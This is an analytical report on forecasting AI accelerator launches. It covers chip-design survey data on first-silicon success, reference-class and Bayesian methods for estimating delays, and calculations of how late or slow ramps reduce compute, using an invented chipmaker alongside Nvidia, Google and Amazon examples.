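Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group run a recurring survey of chip designers. The latest round, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs, whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Designers of CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators were especially well represented, which makes the results more relevant here than those of earlier rounds.

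The survey's best-known measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects in which the first version to come back from the factory is good enough to go into production. Otherwise, the designers have to correct the design and get another version made, which usually takes months. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a success rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey's lead author, Harry Foster, warns against blaming any single cause. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may reflect who answered.

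Siemens EDA's *Part 12* reports that 66% of ordinary chip projects were behind schedule in 2022. Flaherty quotes a Siemens executive who puts the share at 75%, and the 2026 summary gives it only as "most projects".

An experienced team expects to need a second version of a chip and allows time for it, so a 5% success rate doesn't mean that 95% of chips reach customers late. "Behind schedule" refers to the team's internal plan, and the public date can be months later. Three-quarters of chip projects can therefore fall behind their internal plans while five of six accelerators arrive in their promised windows. Siemens sells tools for catching design errors, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

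All of this suggests that a product with a public date will probably miss it, most often by weeks or a few months and occasionally by a year. It doesn't give the distribution of delays for any particular chipmaker.

### Ten launches

Suppose a chipmaker has launched ten accelerators, and promised each launch date about as far in advance as it has for its next chip. Four were on time, three were one quarter late, two were two quarters late and one was four quarters late.

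| Slip | Launches (invented) | Chance for the next chip | Chance of shipping by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| One quarter | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Two quarters | 2 | 20% | 90% |
| Four quarters | 1 | 10% | 100% |

The mean slip is (4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 1.1 quarters, and the median is 1. The chip will probably be late, even though on-time delivery is the single most likely outcome. The worst launch accounts for 0.4 of the 1.1 quarters. Excluding it would lower the mean to about 0.8 but leave the median at 1.

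A forecaster who needs a single date would apply a haircut by moving the announced date back a quarter. A buyer who wants to be 90% sure of having chips when the building opens should plan for a delay of two quarters. A compute forecast is better if it keeps all four outcomes, because the compute lost doesn't rise in proportion to the delay.

The forecaster must add the slip to the same point in the promised window from which past slips were measured. Slips in the real record are measured from the middle of the window, so if a maker promises a chip in the second half of a year, the forecaster should add the slip to the end of September. Adding it to 31 December would count the maker's own safety margin twice.

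#### What ten cases can't settle

Four on-time launches out of ten don't prove that the maker's true rate is 40%. To see how far off it could be, call the true rate *q* and suppose that, before looking at the record, the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. (This is a uniform prior.) After four launches on time and six late, the probability of each value is proportional to

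$$q^4(1-q)^6$$

which statisticians know as a Beta(5, 7) distribution. Its 90% interval runs from 20% to 65%. The maker could be one that keeps a fifth of its promises or one that keeps nearly two-thirds of them, and ten launches aren't enough to tell which.

More data narrows the interval slowly. If eight of twenty launches were on time, the interval would still run from about 25% to 58%. No accelerator maker has twenty comparable launches, the minimum number that the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recommends in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a revision of Flyvbjerg's uplifts for the British transport department.

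Five of the six real accelerators fell within their windows, and the same calculation gives a range of 48% to 95% for them. Counting the cancelled Falcon Shores as a seventh chip that missed its window lowers the range to 40% to 89%. Six chips are far too few to justify quoting the raw 83% as the industry's reliability.

The extremes of the distribution are even less certain than the middle. If the next launch comes from the same process as the ten in the invented record, it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of slipping further than any of them. Using the record's frequencies directly would give no chance to a slip of more than four quarters. None of the ten chips was cancelled, but with the same uniform prior, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the cancellation rate is still 24%. A real forecast should set aside a few per cent of probability for outcomes worse than any in the record. The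 example below leaves these outcomes out, except where noted, to keep the arithmetic short.

These figures also assume that the launches are independent, but accelerator launches often aren't, because the makers share suppliers of packaging and memory. If one shortage delayed three of the ten launches, the record contains less information than ten independent cases would, and the interval should be wider than 20% to 65%.

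### One maker's chips or everybody's

Adding cases from other makers makes the reference class bigger but less relevant. Oxford Global Projects' figures for IT projects show how much the choice of class can change a forecast. Across 1,318 projects worldwide, the median schedule overrun was zero, and 80% of projects overran by 58% or less. Among 36 British projects, the median was 51% and the 80th percentile was 140%. A British team with a 24-month plan could therefore expect to finish on time if it used the worldwide class, or a year late if it used the British one. To be 80% sure of finishing within its schedule, it would have to allow 38 months with the worldwide class and 58 with the British one.

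The consultancy decides such cases mainly with statistical tests, pooling two groups unless they differ significantly. It treats bridges and tunnels as one class because their overruns were similar. British roads differed significantly from foreign ones in benefits and, on most tests, in costs, but not in schedules. The consultancy therefore recommends British data for benefits and costs, and worldwide data for schedules.

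With samples the size of a chipmaker's record, this rule nearly always leads to pooling, because a test on a handful of cases rarely finds a difference even if there is one. Oxford Global Projects compared the schedules of British bridges and tunnels with foreign ones on the strength of three British projects. It found no significant difference, and could hardly have found one. (It acknowledges that the data were scarce.)

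Weighting the two classes avoids an all-or-nothing choice. If the maker has *n* launches with an on-time rate of *q*₁, and the broad class has a rate of *q*₂, a reasonable combined estimate is

$$q = \frac{n\,q_1 + k\,q_2}{n + k}$$

where *k* is the number of the maker's own launches that the broad class is worth. In the example *n* is 10 and *q*₁ is 40%. Wu and colleagues' survey gives a *q*₂ of 29%. With *k* = 10, the combined estimate is 35%.

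The right *k* depends on how much makers differ. If they were all equally punctual, the broad class would deserve nearly all the weight, and if their habits had nothing in common it would deserve almost none. More exactly, if makers' true on-time rates have a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, then

$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1$$

For a mean of 29%, setting *k* to about 10 amounts to assuming that makers typically differ from the mean by 14 percentage points. Nobody has measured that spread for accelerators, so *k* is a judgement, and it matters a lot when a maker's record is short. Nvidia has three entries in the real record, two of them inside their windows, so its raw rate is 67%. The combined estimate is 48% with *k* = 3 and 38% with *k* = 10. A forecaster with so few entries should show the result for more than one value of *k*.

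The broad class can also be narrower than "all technology products". Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in delays between hardware, software and telecoms, which gives some support to pooling across industries. But delays were longer when a company had announced the product to counter a competitor, when the product was more innovative, and when it threatened sales of the company's existing products. Delays were shorter when departments worked well together and senior managers cared about the date. There was weaker evidence that dominant companies, and those with powerful partners, were more punctual. Each point on the questionnaire's scales was associated with a difference of only about half a week to a week, so these factors are useful for choosing between classes but not much use for calculating a date.

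Nvidia has some traits that Wu and colleagues link to fewer delays and some that they link to more. It dominates its market and has customers powerful enough to punish it, but its products are highly innovative, and each one competes with a predecessor that is still selling extremely well. Wu and colleagues found that companies with a successful product on sale were more likely to delay its replacement, and suggest that their managers become less willing to risk replacing it. They had expected these companies to hurry, since customers stop buying the old product while they wait for the new one.

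Experience in designing chips probably matters as well. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success has been especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. Forecasters should therefore give Nvidia's punctuality less weight when predicting delays to a cloud company's first accelerator than when predicting delays to AMD's next one.

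#### Is every chip a special case?

Engineers have a natural objection, which is that averaging past delays can't produce a forecast because no two chips go wrong in the same way. Blackwell needed a new mask because parts of its package expanded by different amounts. That fault was unrelated to the H100's two-month slip, and it doesn't help predict what will go wrong with Feynman, whose stacked silicon will have different problems.

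A reference class is a guide to how much delay faults cause in total, not to which fault will occur. That total can be fairly stable even when the faults differ every time. Bridges and tunnels open late for quite different engineering reasons, yet Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between their schedule overruns. A chip's uniqueness doesn't make its maker's announced date more reliable. If a chip really is unlike its predecessors, the forecaster knows less about it and should use a wider range, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the extra novelty makes a delay more likely.

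The objection holds for changes that affect the whole process. Nvidia moved to yearly updates in 2023, and earlier launches followed a slower schedule. A forecaster can give such cases less weight or drop them. Kahneman and Tversky's formula also takes specific knowledge into account, weighting it by how accurate such knowledge has been in the past.

Some evidence suggests that the outside view works better in practice. Oxford Global Projects' review cites research on 420 building projects in Turkey, where reference classes gave the most accurate early-stage cost forecasts, and two small studies of offshore wind farms. The review concludes that combining the outside and inside views gives the best results. The consultancy sells this kind of forecast, and none of the studies concerned chips, so the case for using the method on accelerators rests more on reasoning than on direct tests.

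### When the date passes

A forecast of a launch date needs revising even when there is no news, because the absence of a launch is evidence. The forecaster rules out the dates that have already passed and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

Four of the ten invented launches shipped on time, so they drop out once the announced quarter ends without a shipment. The remaining six slipped by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 quarters, an average of 11/6, or about 1.8 quarters. If another quarter passes without a shipment, only the slips of 2, 2 and 4 remain, and the average rises to 8/3, or about 2.7 quarters.

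| What the forecaster knows | Cases left | Expected total slip | Chance of shipping in the coming quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announced quarter is about to begin | 10 | 1.1 quarters | 40% |
| It has passed without a shipment | 6 | 1.8 quarters | 50% |
| One more quarter has passed | 3 | 2.7 quarters | 67% |

All these slips are measured from the announced quarter, so the expected launch date moves later almost as fast as time passes. After the first three months of waiting, the expected launch is only about three and a half weeks closer, and the next three months bring it about two weeks closer. By the last row, a forecaster who added one quarter of delay at the start and never revised it would be predicting a launch in a quarter that had already ended.

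The table would be a poor guide after a third quarter without a shipment, because only one launch in the record was that late. By then, the outcomes that the example left out, such as cancellation, matter more than the ones it included. If the forecaster had allowed a 5% chance of cancellation at the start, two missed quarters would raise it to 15%, because the chip would have shipped by then in most of the other cases. At this stage, only longer records from other makers would help much.

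Progress on a project also changes the distribution, mostly by making the worst delays less likely. Oxford Global Projects compared overruns measured from earlier and later points in the planning of public projects. For railways, the median schedule overrun was 20% from either point, but the 80th percentile fell from 78% at the outline business case to 61% at the full business case. If chips behave similarly, which is plausible but untested, the arrival of customer samples should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a year's delay, but not of a delay of a month or two.

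### Weighing a rumour and a denial

In practice the first sign of trouble is usually a press report that the maker denies, as happened with Blackwell in 2024 and with Kyber two years later. Bayes' rule shows how much each should count. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{news} \mid \text{long delay})}{P(\text{news} \mid \text{no long delay})}$$

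The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the news would be if there were a long delay with how likely it would be if there weren't.

A long delay here means two quarters or more. Three of the ten invented launches were that late, so the starting probability is 30% and the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Suppose a trade publication then reports a long delay, and such a report is five times as likely when the delay is real as when it isn't, perhaps because journalists report half of all long delays and wrongly report one for a tenth of the other chips. Multiplying the odds by five gives 2.14, a probability of 68%.

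Suppose the company then denies the delay. If the denial is 0.8 times as likely when the delay is real as when it isn't, the odds fall to 1.71 and the probability falls to 63%, a drop of only five points after the report raised it by 38.

The denial counts for so little because the company would probably have issued it whether or not the chip was late. Wu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Hendricks and Singhal, in which 101 companies that admitted missing a launch date lost an average of 5.25% of their market value. A company whose chip is late therefore has a strong reason to delay admitting it, and a company whose chip is on time will deny the report. If both are equally likely to deny it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 68%.

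Silence can be more informative than a denial. Suppose the ratio of 0.8 for a denial comes from a company that denies 90% of false reports and 72% of true ones. It doesn't deny the other 10% of false reports and 28% of true ones, so silence has a ratio of 2.8 and raises the probability from 68% to 86%.

Denials deserve much more weight if they would be hard to make during a real delay. A company can easily say "Our roadmap is intact" even when a chip is late, especially if it doesn't specify a milestone. Giving investors a dated shipment forecast is riskier for the company, and naming a customer with working machines is stronger evidence still. A statement that is only 0.2 times as likely with a long delay as without one would cancel the report completely and return the probability to 30%.

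The ratio of 5 for the report is the least well-supported number in the calculation. A ratio of 2 would give a final probability of 41% rather than 63%, and a ratio of 10 would give 77%. Forecasters could eventually estimate the ratio from a log of true and false reports, but one hit (Blackwell) and one false alarm (Rubin) are not much data. Until more reports are logged, a forecaster should try several values and check whether the conclusion changes.

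A common mistake is to count repeated reports as independent evidence. Most of the coverage of Blackwell's delay in August 2024 repeated a single report from *The Information*. In the invented case, counting a report and a retelling of it as two independent reports would multiply the odds of a delay by 25 and raise its probability to 91%, before accounting for any denial. A second report should count in full only if it comes from different sources, such as a memory supplier whose orders have moved.

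The last step is to update the distribution of slips with the new probability. The three long delays in the record now share 63% of the probability and the other seven launches share 37%, with the proportions within each group unchanged. The chance of on-time delivery falls from 40% to 21%, the median slip rises from one quarter to two, and the mean rises from 1.1 to 1.8 quarters. If the announced quarter then passes without a shipment, the on-time cases drop out as before, which raises the chance of a long delay to 80% and the mean slip to 2.3 quarters. These figures are the same if the report appears after the missed quarter, as long as it contains real information about the chip. A report after the deadline that merely notes that nothing has shipped adds no information.

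## Working out how much compute a late or slow ramp costs

When a chip arrives two quarters late, its maker usually keeps selling the previous model, and buyers who need compute take that instead. The delay then reduces the world's compute only by the difference in performance between the two chips, for as long as it lasts. A forecaster who subtracts the late chip's whole output can overstate the loss by a factor of two or three.

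Nvidia's old chips have stayed on sale long after their successors arrived. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue, and the company called the move from Hopper, the H100's generation, "nearly complete", according to AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. But sales of H100s and H200s rose the next quarter, according to Epoch AI. Hopper still earned about $2 billion in its 13th quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of a later call. A year later, in Rubin's first quarter on sale, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China alone, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

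### The loss from a late launch

Suppose the invented chipmaker from the previous section ships 1 million chips a quarter, whatever the mix of models, and its new chip provides as much compute as three old ones. It plans a four-quarter ramp from first shipments to full volume, with the new chip making up 25% of shipments in the first quarter, then 50%, 75% and 100%.

The forecast covers eight quarters, starting with the announced one, and counts output in old-chip equivalents. In the first quarter the maker ships 750,000 old chips and 250,000 new ones, which together are worth 0.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 million old chips. The table shows the plan and three ways of falling short of it.

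| Invented maker, millions of old-chip equivalents | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Two quarters late, old chips fill the gap | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Two quarters late, nothing ships in the gap | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| On time, but with an eight-quarter ramp | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 17 |

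If old chips fill the gap, the two-quarter slip reduces the planned 21 million by 4 million, or 19%. If nothing ships while customers wait, the reduction is 6 million, or 29%.

There is a shortcut for the first of these. If the maker ships *n* chips a quarter, the new chip is worth *r* old ones and its share of shipments in quarter *t* is *s*, the quarter's output is

$$n\,[1 + (r-1)\,s_t]$$

A slip of *d* quarters puts *d* quarters with no new chips at the start and pushes the last *d* quarters of the plan out of the forecast period. In those last quarters the new chip would have had a 100% share, so

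$$\text{loss} = n \times (r-1) \times d$$

For the invented maker, that is 1 million × 2 × 2 = 4 million. The shape of the ramp doesn't affect the result. The rule works as long as the quarters pushed out of the period all come after the planned ramp has finished. Here, that holds for slips of up to five quarters.

Because the rule subtracts 1 from the performance ratio *r*, its result is very sensitive to that ratio. One Rubin counts as 4 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, and Dean puts Nvidia's B200, the main Blackwell chip, at 2.5, which makes *r* 1.6. In 8-bit arithmetic Rubin counts as nearly 9 H100e while Blackwell stays at 2.5, so *r* is about 3.5. The ratio roughly doubles between the two formats, but the loss from the same delay more than quadruples, because *r* − 1 goes from 0.6 to 2.5.

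The loss also looks different depending on the date of the forecast. Once the ramp is over, the invented maker's shortfall stays at 4 million old-chip equivalents and stops growing. At the end of the first year it is 3.5 million out of a planned 9 million, or 39%. By the end of the second year it has fallen to 19%, and by the end of a third year at full volume it would be 12%. (If the delay also pushes back the next chip, the loss starts again.)

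#### Why a blanket shift takes off too much

Some forecasters allow for delays by shifting the whole compute curve to the right. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year, a half-year shift cuts the stock at any date by a third. A half-year delay to one chip reduces the invented maker's shipments over two years by only 19%, and reduces its customers' stock by an even smaller share, because the chips they bought earlier are still running. Losing a third of the stock would require something much worse than one late chip, such as half a year with no growth in the world's compute stock.

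The blanket shift's error depends on the growth rate, which doesn't appear in the rule for a single late chip. In the Europe 2031 scenario's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which measures compute by the power it draws, annual growth slows from a historical 3.4 times to about 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031. Moving the curve half a year later removes 46% of the stock when growth is 3.4 times a year, 33% at 2.2 times and 11% at 1.25 times.

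### When old chips can't fill the gap

In practice old chips may fill part of the gap. If φ is the filled share, the loss becomes

$$n \times (r - \varphi) \times d$$

For the invented maker, this gives 4 million when φ is 1, 5 million when it is 0.5 and 6 million when it is 0. The 6 million figure still assumes that old chips make up the rest of the shipments once the ramp begins. If the old line has closed permanently, those chips are lost too, and the eight-quarter total drops from 15 million to 13.5 million.

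Google's TPUs are the clearest example of a production line that closes. Epoch AI says they are made "one chip at a time", with very little overlap between generations. When the TPU v6e went into full production in late 2024, production of the v5e ended. A fault discovered just after such a switch would leave Google with neither chip. This is less of a risk because Google decides when to switch and usually has two chips in production on separate cycles, one for training and a cheaper one for running models.

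Nvidia keeps making its older chips, but it can't always make more of them with the inputs that the new chip leaves unused. In Dean's forecast, TSMC makes Blackwell on its 4N manufacturing process and Rubin on the newer N3, so silicon that TSMC has started for Rubin can't become Blackwells. Rubin also needs HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. A missing Rubin makes room for a Blackwell if the scarce input is one that both chips can use, such as packaging capacity, but not if Nvidia is already selling as many Blackwells as their own process and memory allow.

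Nvidia's results for Rubin's first quarter suggest that the second situation is possible. Data-centre revenue rose by 21%, or about $19 billion, from the previous quarter, according to Blackwood, while Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion. Sales of everything else therefore fell by only about $1 billion, so Rubin's sales were almost entirely in addition to Blackwell's. To replace them, Nvidia would have needed close to $20 billion of extra Blackwells at short notice.

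In the spring, by contrast, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, lowered its estimate of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%. The revision, published in *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), also cut Hopper's share from 10% to 7% because of uncertainty over sales to China, and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71%. TrendForce barely changed its forecast for growth in total shipments, lowering it from 26.8% to about 26%. Multiplying the shares by the total shipments gives the number of chips of each generation.

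| Per 100 high-end GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2025 | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| All | 126.8 | 126.0 |

Rubin and Hopper together lose 13 chips and Blackwell gains 12, so φ is above 0.9. Although there are a quarter fewer Rubins than expected, the year's new compute falls by less than 3% if a Rubin counts as 4 H100e, a Blackwell as 2.5 and a Hopper as 1. At the 8-bit rating, it falls by 10%.

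The two cases probably differ in how much notice the maker had. TrendForce described a shortfall several months before Rubin's launch, when there was still time to order more Blackwells. A maker that finds a fault in the launch month can't get more of its older chips in time, because chips take months to produce. Forecasters could reasonably set φ close to 1 for delays announced two or three quarters ahead and much lower for surprises.

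Buyers can also choose to leave the gap unfilled. If the next chip is three times as fast and only six months away, some will wait for it. Few are doing so in 2026. In 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress reports that customers renewed multi-year leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300, an improved Blackwell, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Every large cloud company that Nvidia supplies was using its Nvidia chips at full capacity. Old chips sell when compute is this scarce, but a forecast for 2029 shouldn't assume that the shortage will last.

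Export rules can also block sales of older chips. AlphaSense reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China and has left them out of its guidance, so a Chinese buyer whose next chip is late could not buy spare Hoppers instead.

Even when old chips fill the gap, they take up space and power. If a data centre is short of electricity, each old chip installed during the delay takes a place that a faster one could have had, possibly for years. The rule leaves this out, so it somewhat underestimates the loss at power-limited sites.

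### An on-time launch with a slow ramp

The last line of the invented maker's table shows a chip that ships on time but takes eight quarters to reach full volume. The total is 17 million, the same as for a two-quarter slip. A record of first shipments would show no delay for this chip, even though customers lose as much compute as they would from one that arrived half a year late.

If a chip's share rises in equal steps over *k* quarters, the ramp loses as much compute as waiting (*k* − 1)/2 quarters and then switching everything at once. A four-quarter ramp equals a wait of 1.5 quarters, and an eight-quarter ramp equals a wait of 3.5. Making any such ramp four quarters longer therefore loses as much compute as launching two quarters later, as long as the forecast runs until both ramps have finished.

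After one year, the late chip has delivered 5.5 million old-chip equivalents and the slow one 6.5 million. The slow chip is ahead because it has been shipping all along, but the late chip reaches full volume in the sixth quarter and catches up by the eighth.

### How quickly real chips have ramped

Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next. Its share of chips was smaller, because a Blackwell costs more than a Hopper. Epoch AI estimates about $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell in a GB200 system and $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. The H20, a weakened Hopper that Nvidia then sold in China, cost little more than $11,000 and made up about 13% of compute revenue. Dividing each chip's revenue by the middle of its price range puts Blackwell at a little over a fifth of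 the units in its first quarter and about half in its second. The invented maker's plan, at 25% and 50%, is roughly a repeat of that ramp.

Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, almost twice Blackwell's figure, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue had tripled in between, so Rubin's share of it was smaller than Blackwell's had been, at just under 19%. Nvidia called both ramps the fastest in its history, eighteen months apart. In dollars both statements were probably true, since a company growing this quickly will set a record with almost any successful product. The share is more useful for a compute forecast. Without a unit count or an average price, nobody outside Nvidia can work out Rubin's share of units, but it is below 19% if a Rubin costs more than a Blackwell.

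Neither chip was on sale for the whole of its first quarter, which distorts the comparison a little, so each chip's second quarter is a better test. In May 2026, Nvidia planned to launch Vera Rubin in the third quarter, ramp up volume in the fourth and reach larger numbers in early 2027, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*.

Rubin sales will have to grow quickly to reach even TrendForce's reduced share of 22%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for February to October 2026 was about $272 billion, and its guidance of $130 billion in total revenue for the quarter to January implies roughly $121 billion more. For Rubin to reach 22% of that year's sales, it would need about 55% of the final quarter's, up from 19% in the previous quarter. This is possible, since Blackwell's share made a jump of about that size. But TrendForce counts chips rather than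 revenue, so the target would be harder to reach if Rubin chips are more expensive than the others, and easier if TrendForce counts chips when they leave for the rack assemblers.

Improved versions of an existing chip ramp faster than new designs. The B300 first shipped in mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up perhaps half of Blackwell sales in the quarter that ended in July and two-thirds in the next. TPU generations ramp even faster, according to the same research, although the TPU v7, a large and expensive chip, entered production in the second half of 2025 and most of its ramp was left for 2026. If the invented maker could switch its whole line at once, its eight-quarter total would be 24 million. If it slipped by two quarters and shipped nothing in the gap, it would still deliver 18 million. That is more than the 17 million it would deliver if it sold old chips during the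 same slip and then took four quarters to ramp.

Amazon's Trainium2 ramped up more gradually than Blackwell, so a forecaster who applied Blackwell's ramp to every accelerator would get Trainium2 wrong. Epoch AI's rough timeline has 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half. In early 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure.

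### What slows a ramp

In its April revision, TrendForce gave four technical reasons for expecting fewer Rubins. The first was the time needed to validate HBM4, because the memory makers' new stacks have to pass Nvidia's tests before Nvidia can build them into products. The others were the change from CX8 to CX9 network hardware, much higher power consumption, and the need to optimize a more advanced liquid-cooling system.

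Memory limits the number of GPUs, while the other three problems mostly delay the racks that contain them. A forecaster who counts finished GPUs may therefore see a healthy ramp while customers wait for racks, as happened when the first Blackwell racks reportedly overheated. In March, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) forecast HBM4 deliveries from the second quarter and Rubin chips around the third, with racks ramping only towards the end of the third quarter, depending on rack assemblers' schedules.

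The suppliers were more confident than TrendForce. In June, server makers said that they would finish the change of products in the second quarter and that business would pick up from the third (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). The first revenue from racks came in August, which fits both their account and TrendForce's April revision, because the first racks can ship early even if the ramp is slow.

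A chipmaker can sometimes avoid a slow ramp by selling a weaker product. In August TrendForce (2026) described this choice for Rubin Ultra. If memory makers validate HBM4e, the successor to HBM4, on schedule, Rubin Ultra's memory can run at 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection. Otherwise Nvidia can use an optimised HBM4 at 11 to 12, which is hardly faster than the best memory in Rubin. Nvidia can also use stacks with fewer layers, which gives each GPU less memory but lets the same supply go into more GPUs. Either option might keep the launch date and the number of chips unchanged but reduce performance, and a forecaster who checked only the dates would miss the loss.

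### Putting slips and ramps in one tree

Launch dates and ramps are both uncertain, and a scenario tree is a simple way to combine them. The tree shows successive possibilities, each with a probability that may depend on the earlier ones. For the invented maker, it branches first on the slip, with probabilities from the maker's ten launches, and then on whether the ramp takes four quarters or eight. The chance of an eight-quarter ramp rises with the slip, from 20% for an on-time chip to 70% for one that is a year late.

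| Slip (invented) | Chance | Chance of a slow ramp | Fast ramp: chance and total | Slow ramp: chance and total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 32%, 21 million | 8%, 17 million |
| One quarter | 30% | 30% | 21%, 19 million | 9%, 15 million |
| Two quarters | 20% | 50% | 10%, 17 million | 10%, 13.25 million |
| Four quarters | 10% | 70% | 3%, 13 million | 7%, 10.5 million |

The chance of each outcome is the product of the chances along its path. For instance, the chance of a two-quarter slip followed by a slow ramp is 20% × 50% = 10%. In the fast column, each quarter of delay reduces the total by 2 million, which matches the rule. In the slow column, the reduction is smaller because the ramp would have reached 100% only in the eighth quarter, so some of the quarters pushed out of the period would have been below full volume.

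Weighting each total by its probability gives a mean of 17.6 million. The median is 19 million. The planned 21 million is the most likely single total, but the maker has only a 32% chance of meeting it. The mean is below the median, the reverse of the usual pattern in compute forecasts, because these scenarios allow the total to fall short of the plan but not exceed it. A forecaster who thinks the maker might launch early, as AMD did with the MI350 series, should add a branch for that.

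The mean is 16% below the plan. Launch delays alone would lower the expected total to 18.8 million, and the possibility of a slow ramp lowers it by another 1.2 million. Someone who corrected the launch date but assumed the planned ramp would have made about two-thirds of the adjustment.

#### Why the branches should depend on each other

Giving every branch the tree's overall 34% chance of a slow ramp would be simpler, but it would lead a buyer to underestimate how bad things could get. The mean would hardly change, moving from 17.6 to 17.5 million, while the spread would narrow. The chance of meeting the plan would fall from 32% to 26%, and the chance of the worst outcome, 10.5 million, would fall from 7% to about 3%. The low end of a 90% interval would rise from 10.5 million to 13 million.

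We can expect a link between a late start and a slow ramp because one fault can cause both. If few of the chips coming off the line work, or too little memory passes its tests, the maker has trouble shipping the first chip and then shipping many.

Blackwell, however, ramped very fast even though its production shipments began about six months later than Huang had told investors in May 2024 to expect. Nvidia had fixed a specific fault by changing a mask, and its suppliers had had half a year to prepare everything else. Rubin launched on time and took a smaller share of revenue in its first quarter. Two launches can't settle the matter, but they don't support a rule that late chips always ramp slowly. The invented 20% to 70% is a judgement, and it suits a delay caused by a lasting memory shortage better than one caused by a design error that the maker has since corrected.

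#### How many branches to draw

Each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of outcomes, and most aren't worth adding. Suppose the forecaster adds a 25% chance that nothing ships while customers wait. If that happens, each quarter of delay removes another million old-chip equivalents. The average slip is 1.1 quarters, so the mean falls by less than 0.3 million. The low end of the 90% interval stays at 10.5 million, and the new worst case, 6.5 million, has a probability under 2%. A planner who has to be ready for that case should include the question, but a central forecast can leave it out.

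Six to ten outcomes are usually enough to calculate with, and three are enough to show to other people. The invented tree reduces to a 32% chance of 21 million, a 39% chance of about 18 million and a 29% chance of about 13 million, with the same mean. Trees work poorly for quantities that vary smoothly, such as the number of chips a factory can make, because splitting them into "high" and "low" adds branches but little information.

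The tree is also easy to update. If the announced quarter passes without a shipment, the two on-time outcomes are ruled out, the mean falls to 15.8 million, and the chance of a slow ramp rises from 34% to 43%. If the chip ships on time, the mean rises to 20.2 million, but there is still a one-in-five chance of a slow ramp.

The earliest direct evidence of which ramp a new chip is on is its share of shipments in its first quarter, which should be 25% on the invented maker's fast ramp and 12.5% on the slow one. Rubin's 19% lies between the two, but that is its share of revenue in an incomplete quarter, and its share of units is probably smaller. Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2027 should make the ramp clearer, because by then the new chip would make up about 50% of units on the fast ramp and 25% on the slow one.

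## Discounting performance claims

The hypothetical maker's plan of 21 million old-chip equivalents depends on its claim that the new chip does the work of three old ones. That claim can be wrong even if every chip ships on time. The maker may change the specification before launch, users may measure a smaller speed-up than advertised, and early systems may lose time to faults and immature software. A forecaster should estimate these gaps separately, because specifications sometimes improve and engineers usually fix early faults.

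### Keeping to one number format

Nvidia rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 35,000 in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. Both figures are "dense", meaning that they assume the chip does all the arithmetic. Nvidia also lists 50,000 for running models in NVFP4, a "sparse" figure that assumes the chip can skip part of the arithmetic.

The H100 reaches about 990 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin's largest figure is about 50 times that, but at 16 bits Rubin is only 4 times as fast as the H100. Most of the difference arises because Rubin's largest figure is for multiplying shorter numbers, which is easier.

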